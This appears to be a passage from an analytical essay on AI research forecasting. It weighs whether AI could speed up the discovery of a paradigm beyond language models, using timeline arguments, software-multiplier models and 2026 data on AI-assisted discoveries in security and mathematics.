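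Byrnes thinks language models will help researchers find this algorithm the way search engines and programming libraries do. Researchers have always had useful tools, so he assumes no unusual speedup. He usually says the wait will probably be 5 to 25 years. If research instead went five times as fast after two years, the basic formula would shorten that to 2.6 to 6.6 years. The two sides can therefore reach very different dates even if they agree on how hard the problem is.

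Comparing AI to programming libraries already seems to understate its contribution to AI research in general, since Claude leads about a quarter of that research at Anthropic. But Byrnes's claim is about one particular kind of research, and companies have little experience using AI for it.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that if language models fall short, there is no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the necessary experiments. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and this commenter expected the cost to fall to $30,000 in five years, but thought such reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years.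 If that is the chance at the human pace, doubling the speed of research from year two raises it to 40%, and making research five times as fast raises it to 70%.

Byrnes and Kokotajlo also differ on how far engineering can replace the missing idea. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant, which a person would learn to do on the job. People who expect language models to be enough tend to describe a research project instead, in which engineers collect e-mails and files from successful restaurant owners or build a simulated restaurant for training. Such projects are often slow or expensive, and are impossible if the data don't exist.

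Kokotajlo's workarounds, such as pooling the lessons of all deployed agents, are projects of this kind. They suit coding, which produces huge amounts of data and can be tested automatically. There is much less training data on inventing paradigms. Alexander lists six landmark discoveries since the 1950s that led to today's language models. An AI could still learn the necessary skills from other research, but it would have to generalize well from limited examples, which is close to the ability that may be missing.

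Alexander expects a short delay for a different reason. AI companies have little incentive to risk a new paradigm as long as scaling up language models keeps working. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. Much of the remaining work would be implementing and testing known ideas, which AI coders could speed up considerably.

Experience with alternatives to the transformer counts mildly against this argument. Another of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that all these designs may share a limitation of the whole approach. Either way, the best-known alternatives don't seem to contain the missing insight.

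The insight may also be smaller than the word "paradigm" suggests. According to Alexander, the sceptic Yann LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning, though not a language model, and Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. One of Byrnes's commenters, who had modelled parts of the brain outside the cortex, expected the insight to add to language models rather than replace them. When a new system replaces less of the existing technology, more of the work is engineering of the kind AI already speeds up.

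### From faster coding to new ideas

Redwood Research estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, this corresponds to a software multiplier of about 2, and to the 59% in the example. Redwood also considered it plausible that one to four years would pass between the automation of engineering and AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields. At a multiplier of 2, that is equivalent to only two to eight years of research at the human pace.

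Faster coding alone could in principle give a larger multiplier. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that the AI Futures Model gives a multiplier of about 15 for unlimited coding labour. With a mid-range ceiling, however, coding a hundred times faster gives only 3.9 in the same model. A multiplier of 5 would require either an enormous coding speedup or some improvement in research taste.

These figures describe research as a whole, and the search for a new paradigm may depend less on experiment compute. Lifland expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips. If Byrnes is right about the successor to language models, the search for it would be research of this kind. He guesses that human-level AI could train from scratch on something like one gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. A company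 could then test many candidates at full size. Even at $200,000 for a human lifetime of computation, a billion dollars would pay for 5,000 runs, so progress would be limited by the supply of ideas worth testing.

If a new method shows its advantage only at large scale, each serious test requires a major training run, and additional coders would spend much of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how well labour can replace compute don't help much here, because they come from years when AI companies were mostly scaling up.

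More experiments may also help little when a field lacks the right concept. Byrnes's example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple and elegant framework. It is hard to see how faster experiments would have produced that framework much sooner, though better judgement about which questions to ask might have.

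Kokotajlo guessed that once autonomous agents make coding ten or a hundred times faster, research taste will have started to improve too. Early results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in AI Futures Project's August update, give this some support. Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks whose results a computer can check. In such tasks, someone has already decided what counts as progress. A researcher looking for a new paradigm has to decide that as well, and may have to accept worse results for a while.

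*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The comparison is a response to researchers who think that AI can contribute to research by itself but so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. In this model, the software multiplier could be high even while the search for insights stays slow. Suppose four fifths of the improvement in algorithms comes from discoveries that AI can make, and AI makes that part six times as fast. Algorithms as a whole then improve 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 = 5 times as fast, although the search for the hardest discoveries has not sped up.

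Even then, AI could help indirectly by freeing people from the easier research. If four fifths of researchers had been doing that work and all of them switched, the harder research would have five times as many people. The AI Futures Model assumes that coders' speed grows with the square root of their number. If the same were true of these researchers, the search would go about 2.2 times as fast without any ideas from AI. This reply to Byrnes works even if he is right about the limits of language models. *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a forum post about the model, makes the related point that because agents run into diminishing returns, it is better to spend on them first and then on people, unless AI can do all of the research.

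The freed researchers would also have to choose the harder problems, and recent trends suggest they might not. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the titles and abstracts of AI papers had become more alike since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Mentions of language models had risen sharply, while other machine learning terms had become less common. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in a comment on Byrnes's essay, estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention away from everything else and leading companies had stopped publishing their research. If language models stalled, some of that attention would probably return. Until then, human researchers may be searching for alternatives more slowly than a forecaster would infer from earlier decades.

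### What AI's own discoveries show

As late as April 2025, Patel could say that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. They have since made many. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the overall rate of public discoveries from about January 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI. These are some of their series as of August:

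| Series | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open problems in mathematics | 13 solved in 2019–2025 | 3 solved, one of them by half |
| NanoGPT contest to train a small language model quickly | About 700 times faster since 2019 | AI contributions, but no clear acceleration |
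| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No acceleration |
| Theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices | Exponent down by 0.0024 since 2010 | No acceleration |

Over a full year, the OpenSSL figure would be about 11 times the 2025 total, and the cURL figure about 8 times. But many of these vulnerabilities were minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded a 45% rise in known vulnerabilities over the previous six months, but only a 10% rise in those that attackers had used. Attacks can lag discovery by years, so this gap may close. For now, the pattern fits the apple-picking model.

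METR concluded that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but considered the evidence weak. For example, three problems on Green's list were solved in the eight months or so after December 2025, two of them with AI. Mathematicians would have solved about 1.2 in that time at the old rate, which suggests a speedup of about 2.4. But even at the old rate, there was about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions. Other results that year included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture was on the mathematician Steve Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.

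In 2025, Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for years despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought that even billions of dollars might not have been enough. He is still right that a problem can go unsolved for a long time, but so had the Jacobian conjecture until Alpöge found the counterexample with a language model's help. A long record of human failure is therefore only weak evidence that AI will fail too.

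The successes also weaken the view that AI can only carry out human ideas. METR collected several cases in which people gave a model almost no specialist guidance. For example, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. METR warned that human expertise can still play a part when people choose the problem, train the model and check the answer.

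A new paradigm is harder in these respects. The Jacobian conjecture had a precise statement, and a computer can check a counterexample. Nobody has stated what is missing for human-level AI, and a promising algorithm may take months of work and a large training run to judge. A count of solved problems also favours AI, because AI can succeed on whichever problems suit it, while the new-paradigm branch needs a solution to one particular problem. By August, AI had helped solve about 2% of the problems still open on Green's list.

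The gaps that Kokotajlo considers plausible are easier to test than this suggests. Researchers can measure data efficiency by giving two algorithms the same small amount of data and comparing how well they perform. They could test continual learning by having an AI do a job for months and recording whether it improves. If the missing insights concern these abilities, AI could search for them using test scores as a guide, much as it searches for a proof.

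The closest public evidence on that kind of search is disappointing. The NanoGPT contest has a clear score and cheap experiments, but by August AI had made only five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. METR found this puzzling, because a research team had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried. Companies may have spent less on such contests than on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, for which Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million worth of AI use.

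Secrecy is another likely explanation. AI companies have good reason not to publish better training methods, and Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing language models. The gains they do announce are mostly refinements of existing systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Contests like NanoGPT also reward refinement, because a new record has to beat a design that people have improved for years, and the first version of a new paradigm might well lose to it.
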